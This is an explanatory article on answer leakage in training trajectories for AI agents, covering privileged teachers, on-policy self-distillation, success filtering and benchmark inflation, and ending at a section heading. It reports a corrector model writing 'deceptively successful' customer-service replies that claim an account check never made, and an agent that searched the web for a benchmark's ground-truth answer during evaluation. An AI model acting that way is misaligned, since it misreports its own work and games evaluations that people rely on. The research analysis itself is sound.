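# Answer leakage in training trajectories and its effect on measured agent performance

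## What is answer leakage in a training trajectory?

Answer leakage occurs when a training trajectory, the record of an attempt at a task, contains information about the solution that nothing earlier in the record could have established. It arises because developers often let something that already knows the solution write or edit the trajectories they use to train AI agents. Those agents will later have to work without the solution.

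In an invented example, a bug report describes exported invoices that are missing their last line. The recorded attempt begins by listing the project's top-level folders. The second step opens `core/text/encoding.py`, one of about four hundred files, and includes a note that the encoder probably drops any line that lacks a newline at the end. Neither the bug report nor the folder listing points to text encoding. Whoever wrote that step had read the developer's fix, which changes four lines of that file. A model that imitates the record learns to pick a file without the evidence needed to choose it, and it will have no fix to read when it works on the next bug.

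### Agents, trajectories and benchmark scores

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus its scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results. The agent attempts a task in turns. In each turn, the model writes its reasoning and an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the environment executes the action and returns an observation. The trajectory is the whole sequence, from the task statement to the last observation. A trajectory used as a training target for another model is called a demonstration. The teacher is the model that produces or scores training targets, and the student is the model that learns from them. One model can play both roles under different prompts.

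A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. SWE-bench Verified, the one that recurs most in work on coding agents, holds 500 real issues from GitHub projects. The agent edits the code, and automated unit tests decide whether the edit resolves the issue. The usual score is pass@1, the probability that the agent solves a task in a single attempt:

$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{m}$$

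Here $N is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of independent runs on each task, and $c_i$ is the number of runs that solved task $i$. A task that the agent solves in three of ten runs contributes 0.3. The formula is the $k = 1$ case of pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) provided an unbiased estimator for pass@k.

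In practice most researchers set $m$ to one and report the fraction solved, which is a noisy estimate. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent configurations ten times on SWE-bench Verified and found that the single-run score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even with sampling randomness turned off. A two-point gap between an agent trained on leaked demonstrations and one trained on clean ones may therefore be due to chance.

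### Two ways of training on trajectories

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the student to reproduce demonstrations token by token, a token being the word or word fragment in which language models read and write. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on building demonstrations for coding agents, writes the objective as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,y_t)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\big]$$

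The visible prefix $h_t$ is everything in the trajectory before turn $t$: the task statement, the earlier responses and what the environment returned. The recorded response at that turn is $y_t$, the dataset of $(h_t, y_t)$ pairs is $\mathcal{D}$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the student with adjustable weights $\theta$. The loss falls as the student gives the recorded response a higher probability. It does not depend on whether $h_t$ contains any reason for $y_t$, so the student is trained to reproduce the unexplained file opening at step two like every other step, even if the trajectory ends in a correct patch.

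Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, introduced on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which needs no written demonstration at all. The student reads only the problem $x$ and writes its own attempt $\hat{y}$. The same model then reads that attempt a second time, now with a reference solution $y^\star$ in its prompt. On this second pass it writes nothing; it only yields, at each position of the attempt, a probability for every possible next token. Training pulls the student's probabilities towards the informed ones:

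$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y^\star,\,\hat{y}}\Big[\sum_{n} D(q_n \,\|\, p_n)\Big]$$

The student's next-token distribution at position $n$ of the attempt, $p_n$, is conditioned on the problem and the attempt so far. The informed teacher's distribution, $q_n$, is also conditioned on $y^\star$. $D$ measures how far apart the two distributions are, and the expectation averages over problems and the student's attempts. Where the teacher gives a token more probability than the student does, the update raises the student's probability for that token. Zhao and colleagues freeze the teacher at the model's starting weights, so only the student changes.

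Their sample prompt asks for the derivative of $3x^2+2x-5$ at $x=2$, and the teacher's version adds the worked solution ending in 14. Suppose the student's attempt began with "The answer is". The teacher would already favour 14, even though the attempt contains no working yet. So in OPSD, the student can write the entire trajectory itself while the answer still enters through the teacher's probabilities. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a critical review of the method, describe the teacher as better informed than the student but no stronger, and warn that the student may come to rely on information it will not have at test time.

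### What the visible prefix supports

An oracle is any source that holds the correct solution, such as a reference patch (the developer's own fix), an answer key or an earlier successful run. A step leaks when it carries information from an oracle that the visible prefix doesn't support. The information can be a file name, a diagnosis, a number or just a choice of where to look. For example, "The encoder drops the last line" is a leak at step two, when nothing in the prefix supports it, but not at step thirty, after a test has shown the encoder doing it. In OPSD, the same test applies to the target probabilities, which leak when they favor a next token that the attempt so far gives no reason to prefer.

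Researchers in neighbouring fields describe much the same idea under other names. In coding, *From Patches to Trajectories* warns of "edits, claims, or file references no honest investigation could yet support". *IdeaTrail* (2026), which reconstructs how a research proposal might have come about, calls it target leakage when early turns depend on the method, terminology or decision rule of the finished proposal. *HEAL* (2026), on mathematical reasoning, labels a solution a "shortcut" if it works backward from the reference answer or introduces the result without deriving it. An early statement of the answer is one visible sign of leakage. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a chain of reasoning as "answer-first" if the correct answer appears in its first fifth.

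A step is grounded, rather than leaking, when the task statement and earlier observations support all its claims and references. But an ungrounded step isn't always a leak, because models also guess and invent file names, and sometimes they guess right. A lucky guess looks the same as a leak in the text, so distinguishing them requires knowing who wrote the step and what they had seen.

Conversely, the answer can shape a trajectory that contains no suspicious sentence. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) measures this by comparing the model's uncertainty about each next token with the answer in view and with the answer hidden. If uncertainty is much lower on average with the answer in view, the answer influenced the writing throughout, even if none of its words appear. In a coding agent's trajectory, every step might look defensible,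 yet the agent never opens a wrong file. The definition of leakage has to cover choices as well as words because the answer's influence may show only in the choices taken together.

### Neighbouring problems

An oracle can be used in training without leaking answers. In the standard recipe for coding demonstrations, the teacher sees only the issue, the repository and a working environment. The curator then runs the issue's tests, which serve as the oracle, on the final patch and keeps the trajectories that pass. This adds no information to the trajectories because the oracle only selects among finished attempts. The recipe still has faults. On SWE-Gym, a pool of real Python issues, *From Patches to Trajectories* found that 7.6% to 9.3% of the trajectories kept this way, depending on the teacher, had used up their hundred-step budget without finishing normally and passed the tests by accident.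 The teacher also never produced a passing patch on 65 to 70% of the issues, so the hardest tasks contributed no demonstrations. That gap is the main reason people are tempted to let the teacher or the curator look at the fix.

Contamination, the presence of test questions and their solutions in training data, is a different fault. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix, or verbatim details of the problem statement, for certain tasks in the benchmark. Such a model was trained on answers to the test itself. Leaked demonstrations can come from tasks that don't overlap with the test, in which case the student learns to conclude too early without learning any of the test's answers.

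An agent can also find the answer during the test itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) grades the severity of this leakage for agents that search the web, from search results that expose only a benchmark's name or question identifiers to a page that contains both the question and its correct answer. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that was working on a question about a specialty food shop when it came across a research paper that printed the benchmark's answer. The agent then called its page reader with the stated goal of finding "the ground truth answer" to that question. *Glasseek* also uses the term "cross-agent trajectory leakage" for cases where a published trace of another agent's attempt reaches the agent under evaluation. This can happen at test time even if the evaluated agent's training data contained no leaked answers.

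### Aided and unaided scores

An unaided score is task success with no oracle information in the prompt, tools or environment. An aided score is task success when such information is available, and it can be much higher. *From Patches to Trajectories* turned reference fixes into lists of the facts and milestones a solver would need, then gradually revealed those lists to a solver that had not seen the fix. The solver's pass@1 rose from roughly 29–35% to 94–97%. The higher figure can be used to check that the lists are complete, but not to measure what the solver can do.

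Inflation is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the agent's unaided score on tasks whose solutions it has never seen. The solutions must be new to the agent because a contaminated model can have the answers in its weights even when its prompt contains nothing helpful.

Under these definitions, leaked demonstrations do not by themselves inflate an agent's measured performance. If the test tasks are new to the agent and nothing gives it the answer, its score measures what it can do alone, whether the leak made it better or worse. Inflation occurs only when the solution contributes directly to the reported figure. For example, the evaluation might reuse training tasks or leave the teacher's hints in the prompt, or a developer might quote the success rate of demonstrations whose author had read the fix.

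The meaning of a benchmark score depends on whether the model had already seen the solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* reports that frontier models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified with longer tasks. If the models solved unseen tasks unaided, a buyer could use those scores to judge how much of such work they can do alone. But any part of the rise that came from exposure to the solutions would give the buyer no information about performance on a new repository. OpenAI judged that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen.

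### Earlier teachers that knew more than their students

The idea of training with information that is unavailable later is older than language-model agents. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist called it learning using privileged information in *A new learning paradigm* (2009). A learner ordinarily receives pairs $(x, y)$, an example and its label. Here it receives triplets $(x, x^\star, y)$, where $x^\star$ is extra information available only during training. *Learning Using Privileged Information* (Vapnik and Izmailov, 2015) gives the example of predicting a patient's condition three weeks after surgery from what doctors know beforehand. For past patients, the hospital also has records of complications during the operation and symptoms in the following weeks. Those records can help the learner find a prediction rule, but the rule must use only pre-operative data.

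Their method was a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. It used the privileged records to estimate how difficult each training example was, and therefore which errors to tolerate. In the ideal case, the theory shows that about 320 examples are enough for a guarantee that would otherwise take 100,000. The student never imitates anything the teacher wrote, so there is no trajectory for an answer to leak into.

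Work on agents introduced imitation. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) trained a driving agent in the CARLA simulator and gave it a true map of the scene, showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians. This privileged agent then taught a second agent that had only a single forward-facing camera. The teacher could provide the action it would take in any situation the student reached, much as the informed copy in OPSD scores whatever the student writes. The camera-only agent was the first to complete every task in the original CARLA benchmark. Its score was unaided because it drove without the map.

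The cheating probably did no harm because a camera shows most of what matters on the map. In general, according to *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026), such teaching fails unless the student can work out from its own inputs whatever the teacher concluded from the privileged ones. A pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, who is on the map but invisible to the camera, would be the driving equivalent of the file at step two.

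Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, brought the technique to written reasoning. They had the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J answer each question with a short rationale, and kept the rationales that ended in the right answer. When the model got a question wrong, they told it the answer and asked for a new rationale. They then removed the hint and trained the model on the result as if it had reasoned unaided. This makes a leak possible because the model sees both the question $x$ and the answer $y$ when it writes the new rationale $r$, which therefore comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$ instead of $p(r \mid x)$.

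Adding hinted rationales to the training data generally improved accuracy when the model was tested without hints. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 72.5% on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA, but only slightly, from 10.1% to 10.7%, on grade-school mathematics. The appendix to *STaR* also records an early visible leak, which Zelikman and colleagues call hint short-cutting, that appeared when they left some hints in the training examples. One question asks where Billy might have been if he bought coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that an airport is a place where people can wait for flights, and concluded that the answer was therefore the train station.

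## How does the answer get into a demonstration?

Developers reveal solutions mainly to get demonstrations for tasks that a teacher can't solve alone, such as the 65 to 70% of SWE-Gym issues on which unaided teachers never produced a passing patch. *From Patches to Trajectories* used the revealed fixes to recover demonstrations for issues like these. A student trained on the full recovered set solved 50.4% of SWE-bench Verified unaided, while one trained on a random subset no larger than the conventional dataset solved 42.4%. Some of that gap may be due to the larger dataset. But the conventional method did not catch up even when the teacher made four times as many extra attempts without the fix.

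Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, runs into the same problem. In a common version called GRPO, the model attempts each task several times, and training scores attempt $i$ by comparing its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward is zero, so every $A_i$ is zero and the task contributes nothing to training. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, assembled 20 hard agent tasks, and their starting model failed 17 of them in all three tries.

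The answer can enter a trajectory through the teacher's prompt, a simulated environment, a model that rewrites failed steps, or material left over from building the task.

### Write-ups in the teacher's prompt

The most direct method is to show the teacher a solution, or an account of one, before it starts. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*. CTF-Dojo is their collection of 658 capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which contestants look for a hidden string called a flag. Each challenge runs in its own isolated container. Contestants often publish write-ups of how they solved a challenge. Zhuo and colleagues collected 8,361 write-ups, matched 252 of them to 150 of the challenges, and gave the teacher the matched write-ups as hints.

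The six models tested solved an average of 217 challenges when prompts included any available write-up, up from 168 without write-ups. Only the 150 challenges with a write-up could benefit, and the 49 extra successes equal about a third of that number. The weakest model had the largest relative gain, from 12.9% to 21.1%. These higher figures are aided scores on training tasks, and they measure how many demonstrations a developer can collect.

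Zhuo and colleagues cut the flags out of the write-ups, and two of them checked the result. They told the teacher to use a write-up's strategy without referring to it. They then deleted the write-ups from the trajectories, and two of them read a random 20% to confirm that the reasoning neither copied nor paraphrased the hints. Some challenges generate a new flag for every attempt, so a flag copied from a write-up would fail.

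Most of these checks deal with wording. A teacher that silently follows a write-up can still pick the right approach on its first try, and deleting the write-up removes the only text that explained the choice. Removing the flag from the write-up doesn't prevent this, because most of a write-up describes the method.

Training on 486 of the demonstrations still raised a 32-billion-parameter student's average unaided score on three other security benchmarks from 22.0% to 31.9%. But at least 124 of the 274 challenges in that training set had no write-up, so it's unclear how much the hinted demonstrations contributed to the improvement.

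### Hints from a simulated environment

Many old competition challenges no longer have a working environment, so Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, replaced the environment with a language model. One copy of the model played the contestant and saw only the challenge. Another played the computer's command line, with the write-up and the flag in its prompt, and made up the output of each command. When the contestant kept making mistakes, the simulated command line could insert a short hint between special tags, such as a suggestion to look at a file again. Zhuo and colleagues found that the contestant struggled to capture flags without these hints.

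This moves the leak from the agent's steps to its observations. After a hint, the visible prefix justifies the agent's next step, but a real computer would never have given that hint. If the tagged hints stay in the training data, the student learns to act on advice it won't receive at test time. Stripping them out instead teaches the student to change direction for no visible reason.

Ordinary output could also leak the answer. A model given the name of the relevant file might invent a listing in which that file stands out, and a search for hint tags would not find this leak.

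Fine-tuning on 9,464 of these trajectories still raised the same 32-billion-parameter model's unaided average from 22.0% to 33.4%. Evidently, demonstrations collected with oracle hints can be useful for training.

### Correctors that know the marking criteria

A model that knows the solution can also repair a student's failed attempt instead of writing a new one. Chen and colleagues do this when all eight of a student's attempts at a task have failed. The student starts the task again, and the same model takes on three more roles under different prompts. As validator, it compares each step with the evaluation criteria and flags mistakes likely to make the attempt fail. As corrector, it rewrites the flagged step in the student's style, still with access to the criteria. As verifier, it accepts or rejects the rewrite. A further filter drops rewrites that the student would have been very unlikely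 to produce. If the repaired attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures in the training batch, where it serves much the same purpose as a demonstration.

Since one model plays every part, the corrector is no more skilled than the student. Its advantage is that it has the criteria.

An example from a customer-service benchmark shows how the criteria can leak. A customer of a simulated phone company is in France and can't send picture messages. The student tried to reset the phone's network settings itself, which only the customer can do. As a test, Chen and colleagues had removed the instruction that tells the corrector to conceal the hidden information it is given. The rewritten reply correctly asked the customer to reset the settings and restart the phone. But it also addressed him as John, a name he had never given, and claimed to have checked his account. The reasoning behind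 the reply cited an internal line number and 15.1 GB of data use. The verifier found no support for any of these details in the visible conversation.

Chen and colleagues call such replies "deceptively successful" because they achieve the required outcome. The verifier rejected this one, but a verifier that tested only the outcome would have accepted it, and training would then have rewarded the student for claiming a check it never made. The decision to reset the network settings was not a leak, because the student had chosen that action before the corrector stepped in.

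During training on these tasks, the verifier rejected 3,573 of 8,739 corrections, or about 41%. The verifier also rejects corrections for invented tool results, wrong arguments and unreasonable next steps, so this figure is not a leak rate.

### Experts that revise a student's reasons and actions

In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2025) tested LEAP, an earlier method of this kind, on household chores in a text game called ALFWorld. The student first plays the game. A teacher then receives the record of play and facts that the game hides from the student, and rewrites the student's reasons and actions where they need improvement. The student trains on the revised steps and plays again.

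In one game, the student has to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. The teacher knows that the mug is on shelf 3. When the student decides to look by the toaster, the teacher redirects it to shelf 1, explaining that mugs are commonly found on shelves or in cabinets. This reason is sensible and doesn't mention shelf 3, but it would equally justify searching the cabinets, and the teacher knew the mug was on a shelf.

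Later, the student picks up the mug and heads straight for the cabinet, and the teacher tells it to heat the mug first. That correction doesn't leak the answer, because heating the mug is part of the stated task.

Choudhury and Sodhi told the teacher not to reveal its hidden information, and they varied how heavily it relied on that information. The student played the test games without the hidden information. Its success rate was 73.1% when the teacher had made minimal use of the information, 91% with moderate use, and only 5.22% with excessive use. In their main experiment, the student scored 65.7% before receiving any corrections.

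Their theory describes the trade-off. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total reward that a student $\pi$ earns over $T$ steps, and $J(\pi^E)$ the total for the privileged teacher. After $N$ rounds of training, at least one version of the student satisfies

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H(\pi^E)\,\big[\epsilon(\pi^E,T) + \gamma(N)\big]$$

The term $\epsilon(\pi^E,T)$ is the realizability gap, the average difference between the choices of the teacher, which knows the hidden facts, and those of the best possible student that has only the visible history. The term $\gamma(N)$ is the error left by imperfect training, and $H(\pi^E)$ reflects how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A teacher that walks straight to shelf 3 in every such game earns a high reward, but the gap is large because no student could know where to go. The student's guarantee can therefore weaken as the teacher's reward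 increases.

### Leftovers from building the task

Sometimes the answer gets into a demonstration because a developer stores it next to the task. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose and run statistical tests on synthetic data. Each task has four files: a study description, a question, a dataset and an answer key. The agent should see only the first three.

The task in one package is to determine whether two groups of web servers respond at different speeds. Its key specifies the Mann–Whitney test, with a p-value of 0.0184. This test compares ranks, so a few extreme values have little effect on it. The key also lists the tempting mistake, a Welch's t-test with a p-value of 0.0712, which would miss the difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. A teacher with access to the key could dismiss the t-test before looking at the data.

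Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 4,611 trajectories for these tasks. Before training on them, Miao and colleagues removed "teacher-only metadata and any answer-key leakage" from both the prompts and the targets. They kept 3,851 trajectories, or about 84%, after all their quality filters, including those for malformed records and wrong conclusions, so the figure doesn't show how many trajectories contained a leak.

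Some of the prompts include an extra sentence about the data, such as a warning that response times are heavily skewed. This sentence is part of the task, not a leak, as long as the student's prompt includes it too. If a developer gave it to the teacher but left it out of the student's prompt, that prompt would no longer justify the same choice of test.

### What a leaked step looks like

Leaked steps take several recognisable forms. The first and third examples in the table are invented, the second comes from the customer-service reply above, and the last applies the server task's real answer key to an invented report.

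| Form of leak | Example | What would have justified it |
|---|---|---|
| Open mention of the solution | "The reference patch changes this function, so I will start here." | Nothing, since the agent has no reference patch |
| A file or identifier not yet seen | The reasoning cites an internal line number | An account lookup that returned the number |
| A cause stated before its symptom | At step two, a note blames the encoder for the missing invoice line | A test that shows the encoder dropping the line |
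| A value copied from the key | The report gives a p-value of 0.0184 before any code has run | Output from the statistical test |

Open mentions are the easiest to catch, and developers often forbid them in the teacher's instructions. Chen and colleagues' corrector, for example, must never use the words "reference", "groundtruth" or "evaluation criteria". But the teacher still has the answer, so it may follow the rule and present the same conclusion as its own idea. The demonstration then states a cause too early instead of openly mentioning the answer.

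A value copied from the answer key can pass a check that relies on the same key. In the customer-service tasks, the verifier has to reject a tool argument that differs from a value specified in the evaluation criteria or contradicts the conversation. A value that matches the criteria satisfies both rules even if nothing in the conversation supports it, as long as nothing contradicts it. The verifier for Chen and colleagues' navigation tasks is stricter on this point because it rejects any new parameter that the agent could not have derived from the question and the visible history.

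The redirection to shelf 1 fits none of the rows. Only a pattern across many games would reveal it, such as a teacher whose sensible guesses are right far too often.

### Why checking the final result does not remove leaks

Developers usually keep only the trajectories that succeed. This removes a leak only when the leak causes a failure, as with a copied flag that is no longer valid. Other leaks remain because the success check covers only the result, not the steps that led to it. For example, a unit test runs on the final patch, which is the same whether the agent found the faulty file by investigating or opened it because the teacher had read the fix.

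Filtering on success can also increase the proportion of leaked trajectories. Let $L$ be the event that a trajectory contains a leak and $S$ the event that it succeeds. Among the trajectories that a developer keeps, the share with leaks is

$$P(L \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid L)\,P(L)}{P(S \mid L)\,P(L) + P(S \mid \neg L)\,P(\neg L)}$$

This is larger than the original share $P(L)$ whenever leaked attempts succeed more often than clean ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 200 of 1,000 attempts contain a leak, and that 90% of those succeed, against 30% of the others. The filter keeps 180 leaked trajectories and 240 clean ones, so the leaked share rises from 20% to 43%. On harder tasks, where perhaps 2% of clean attempts succeed, it keeps 180 leaked trajectories and 16 clean ones, and the share reaches 92%. Developers reveal answers for these hard tasks in particular.

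Other selection rules can have the same effect. Preferring short trajectories favours agents that skip the investigation, and *From Patches to Trajectories* warns that aggressive shortening encourages unsupported shortcuts. In *Cyber-Zero*, a language model also checked whether each trajectory agreed with the original write-up. This check may remove invented solutions, but it also favours trajectories that follow the write-up closely.

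Two experiments removed a check on individual steps but still required each trajectory to succeed. *From Patches to Trajectories* lets a curator use the fix to edit some of a teacher's steps, and its method normally rejects edits that the visible prefix doesn't support. Without that check, every trajectory in the training set still passed its tests, but the student's unaided score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, and a smaller student's score fell by 8.2 points.

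Chen and colleagues saw larger drops when they removed their verifier. Unaided success on the phone-company tasks fell from 61.4% to 38.6%, close to the 36.8% that ordinary GRPO achieved with no corrections. On the navigation tasks it fell from 57.3% to 26.0%, well below ordinary GRPO's 35.3%. Because the verifier catches other faults as well as leaks, these drops can't be attributed to leakage alone. But on the navigation tasks, the student would have done better without the repaired attempts in its training data, even though all of those attempts had succeeded.

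## Why does a student that never sees the answer still learn from the leak?

The answer reaches the student through its training targets, even though its prompt never contains it. The damage depends on whether the student could have made the teacher's choice using only its own information.

### A bug in one of four files

Suppose every training task has a bug in one of four files. The bug report doesn't indicate which one, and each file is equally likely to have the bug. The teacher has read the fix, so it names the right file in its first step. The student could find the file by running a failing test, but no demonstration includes that step.

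If the student can't tell the tasks apart, it minimises its SFT loss by giving each file a probability of 25%. The loss on the step that names the file is then $-\ln(1/4) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Favouring one file would raise the average loss, because the loss would rise more on the tasks where the bug is elsewhere than it would fall on the rest.

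A student that starts with better habits might run the test 80% of the time and name each file 5% of the time. Its unaided success rate is 85%, because the test always reveals the file and a quarter of its guesses are right. But its loss is $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.00 nats, because it gives the teacher's step a probability of only 5%. Training lowers the loss by moving probability from testing to guessing.

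Real bug reports differ in wording, so a large model can also memorise which report goes with which file. Memorising brings the training loss to zero but doesn't help with a new report.

| Student | Training loss (nats) | Right file on new tasks, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the test 80% of the time | 3.00 | 85% |
| Guesses among the four files | 1.39 | 25% |
| Has memorised the training tasks | 0 | 25% |

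The best student has the highest loss. A developer who watched only the loss would see steady improvement while the agent stopped investigating.

OPSD also pushes the student toward the right file at the first step, where the informed teacher gives opening that file a higher probability than running the test. If the student runs the test anyway, the output identifies the file, and the teacher's and student's predictions agree from then on. With leaked demonstrations, the student trains only on the teacher's path, so it gets no training on what to do after a test.

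### The imitation gap

Researchers met this problem in simulated robots and games before they met it in language models. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, called the difference between the teacher's behaviour and what the student learns from it the imitation gap. They proved that a student trained to imitate a better-informed teacher learns the average of the teacher's behaviour over every situation that looks the same to the student:

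$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^{\text{teach}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big]$$

$S$ is the full situation, $f(S)$ is the part the student can observe, and $o$ is a particular observation. The proof assumes that the student can represent any rule based on its observations and that training finds the best one. In the four-file task, the average is a uniform guess.

An average of good actions can be a bad action. In one of their examples, Poisoned Doors, an agent faces $N$ doors. The first pays 1 but needs a fixed code that the agent must discover by trial and error. One of the others, chosen at random each time, pays 2, and the rest cost 2. The teacher knows which door pays 2 and always opens it. A student that imitates this teacher picks at random among the unlocked doors, with an expected return of

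$$-2\cdot\frac{N-3}{N-1}$$

With four doors, the student loses about 0.67 per game on average, although learning the code would guarantee a gain of 1. When Weihs and colleagues ran the task, pure imitation scored −0.59, while reinforcement learning alone, which ignores the teacher, scored 0. Their own method scored 1 by imitating the teacher only where the student could predict what the teacher would do.

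They found a similar pattern in more realistic simulated buildings, with teachers that followed the shortest path. When the agent received the coordinates of its destination, imitation succeeded 76.7% of the time, close to the 79.0% for reinforcement learning. When it had to find an object of a given type, imitation succeeded only 13.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% for reinforcement learning. This is likely because an agent that knows its destination can work out much of the shortest path, while an agent that has to search can't. An agent looking for a bug in a repository has to search in much the same way.

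Another experiment varied how far the teacher and student could see on a grid. The student became nearly optimal when its teacher saw exactly as far as it did, but performed much worse when the teacher saw even slightly farther. The widest gaps did not always produce the worst students, so the size of the information gap alone doesn't predict how much performance suffers.

This account also fits Choudhury and Sodhi's household-chores experiment, in which the student did far worse after training with a teacher that relied heavily on hidden object locations.

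### The part of the loss that the student can't remove

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin et al., 2026) applied the same reasoning to OPSD and calculated how much of the loss comes from the hidden answer.

At one position in the student's attempt, let $p(v)$ and $q(v \mid y^\star)$ be the probabilities that the student and the informed teacher give to the next token $v$. Both also depend on the problem and the attempt so far, which the notation leaves out. Several solutions may be possible given what the student knows, and averaging the teacher over them gives

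$$\bar q(v) = \mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\big[q(v \mid y^\star)\big]$$

The OPSD loss at this position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure the distance between teacher and student, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\Big[\sum_v q(v \mid y^\star)\,\ln\frac{q(v \mid y^\star)}{p(v)}\Big]$$

Multiplying and dividing by $\bar q(v)$ inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\Big[\sum_v q(v \mid y^\star)\,\ln\frac{q(v \mid y^\star)}{\bar q(v)}\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{y^\star}\Big[\sum_v q(v \mid y^\star)\,\ln\frac{\bar q(v)}{p(v)}\Big]$$

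The logarithm in the second term doesn't depend on $y^\star$, so averaging over solutions simply replaces $q(v \mid y^\star)$ with $\bar q(v)$. That term becomes the KL divergence between the averaged teacher and the student. The first term is, by definition, the mutual information between the teacher's next token $V$ and the solution $Y^\star$, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. The result is

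$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q \,\|\, p) + I(V; Y^\star)$$

The student can bring the first term to zero by matching the averaged teacher, but it can't change the second, which doesn't contain $p$. In the four-file task, the mutual information is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. The student that usually runs the test also has a KL term of $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, for a total of 3.00.

The mutual information also depends on what the attempt has already established. Once a test has shown which file is faulty, the fix gives the teacher no new information about which file to open, and the term for that choice falls to zero. The mutual information is therefore a rough measure of answer leakage in OPSD. It is rough because it also counts harmless influences, such as the teacher adopting the solution's wording.

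Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026) derived the same floor in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* and added that the ideal student is at least as uncertain as its teacher is on average. In the four-file task, the student that matches the teacher's average prediction is as uncertain as possible, even though the teacher is certain every time.

They also tested where the hidden solution makes the most difference. They cut off attempts at math problems by Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, and had it continue with or without the solution in its prompt. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without it. On attempts that had originally succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. About 72% of the attempts used in training had not produced a correct answer, many of them because they hit the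 length limit first. So most of the training was on attempts where the teacher relied most on information the student lacked.

A teacher's success with extra information may reveal little about what the student can learn. *PAST* (2026) proves this with an artificial task in which a response is a string of $T$ binary digits and counts as correct if all of them are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or about 0.2% for ten digits. The teacher knows the last digit of the student's attempt and would repeat it at every position, so it always succeeds. The mutual information between that digit and the teacher's choice is $\ln 2$ at every position. But the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 given the digits before it, so the teacher averaged over both cases is as random as the student, and the ideal update leaves the student unchanged.

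### Why the average update is clean and single updates are not

The mutual information doesn't depend on the student, so it contributes nothing to the average gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights on average. Yang and colleagues therefore call the average gradient benign. But training never follows this average exactly, because it uses small batches of problems, each paired with a particular solution.

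The difference is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into probabilities. As Robert and Qader explain, the gradient for each logit is proportional to the student's probability minus the teacher's. It splits into two parts:

$$p(v) - q(v \mid y^\star) = \big[p(v) - \bar q(v)\big] + \big[\bar q(v) - q(v \mid y^\star)\big]$$

The first bracket pulls the student towards the averaged teacher. The second depends on the particular answer and averages to zero over all possible answers.

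The student that gives each of the four files 25% already matches the average, so its first bracket is zero. If the bug is in file A, the second bracket still pushes A's logit up in proportion to 0.75 and each of the others down in proportion to 0.25. The next task may push file C up instead. These pushes would cancel in the long run if every task looked identical, but the bug reports differ, so each push mostly affects reports that resemble the one that produced it. The student can therefore memorise by keeping both pushes.

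Yang and colleagues use this split to explain why a student might improve at first and then get worse. Early in training, the student is far from the averaged teacher, so the useful pull dominates. As the student gets closer, that pull fades while the answer-specific pushes stay the same size. They argue that these pushes then accumulate into links between questions and answers. This is plausible but unproven, because pushes that average to zero need not accumulate in a harmful direction. Their formula for the size of the pushes also leaves out interactions between tokens, as their appendix acknowledges.

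The average gradient can itself be harmful. For the student that runs the test 80% of the time, the averaged teacher never runs it, so the average gradient pushes the test's logit down. This teaches the student to stop running the test, even though the update contains no information about any particular answer. Cancelling all the answer-specific noise would prevent memorisation but leave the imitation gap.

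### Mentions of an invisible solution

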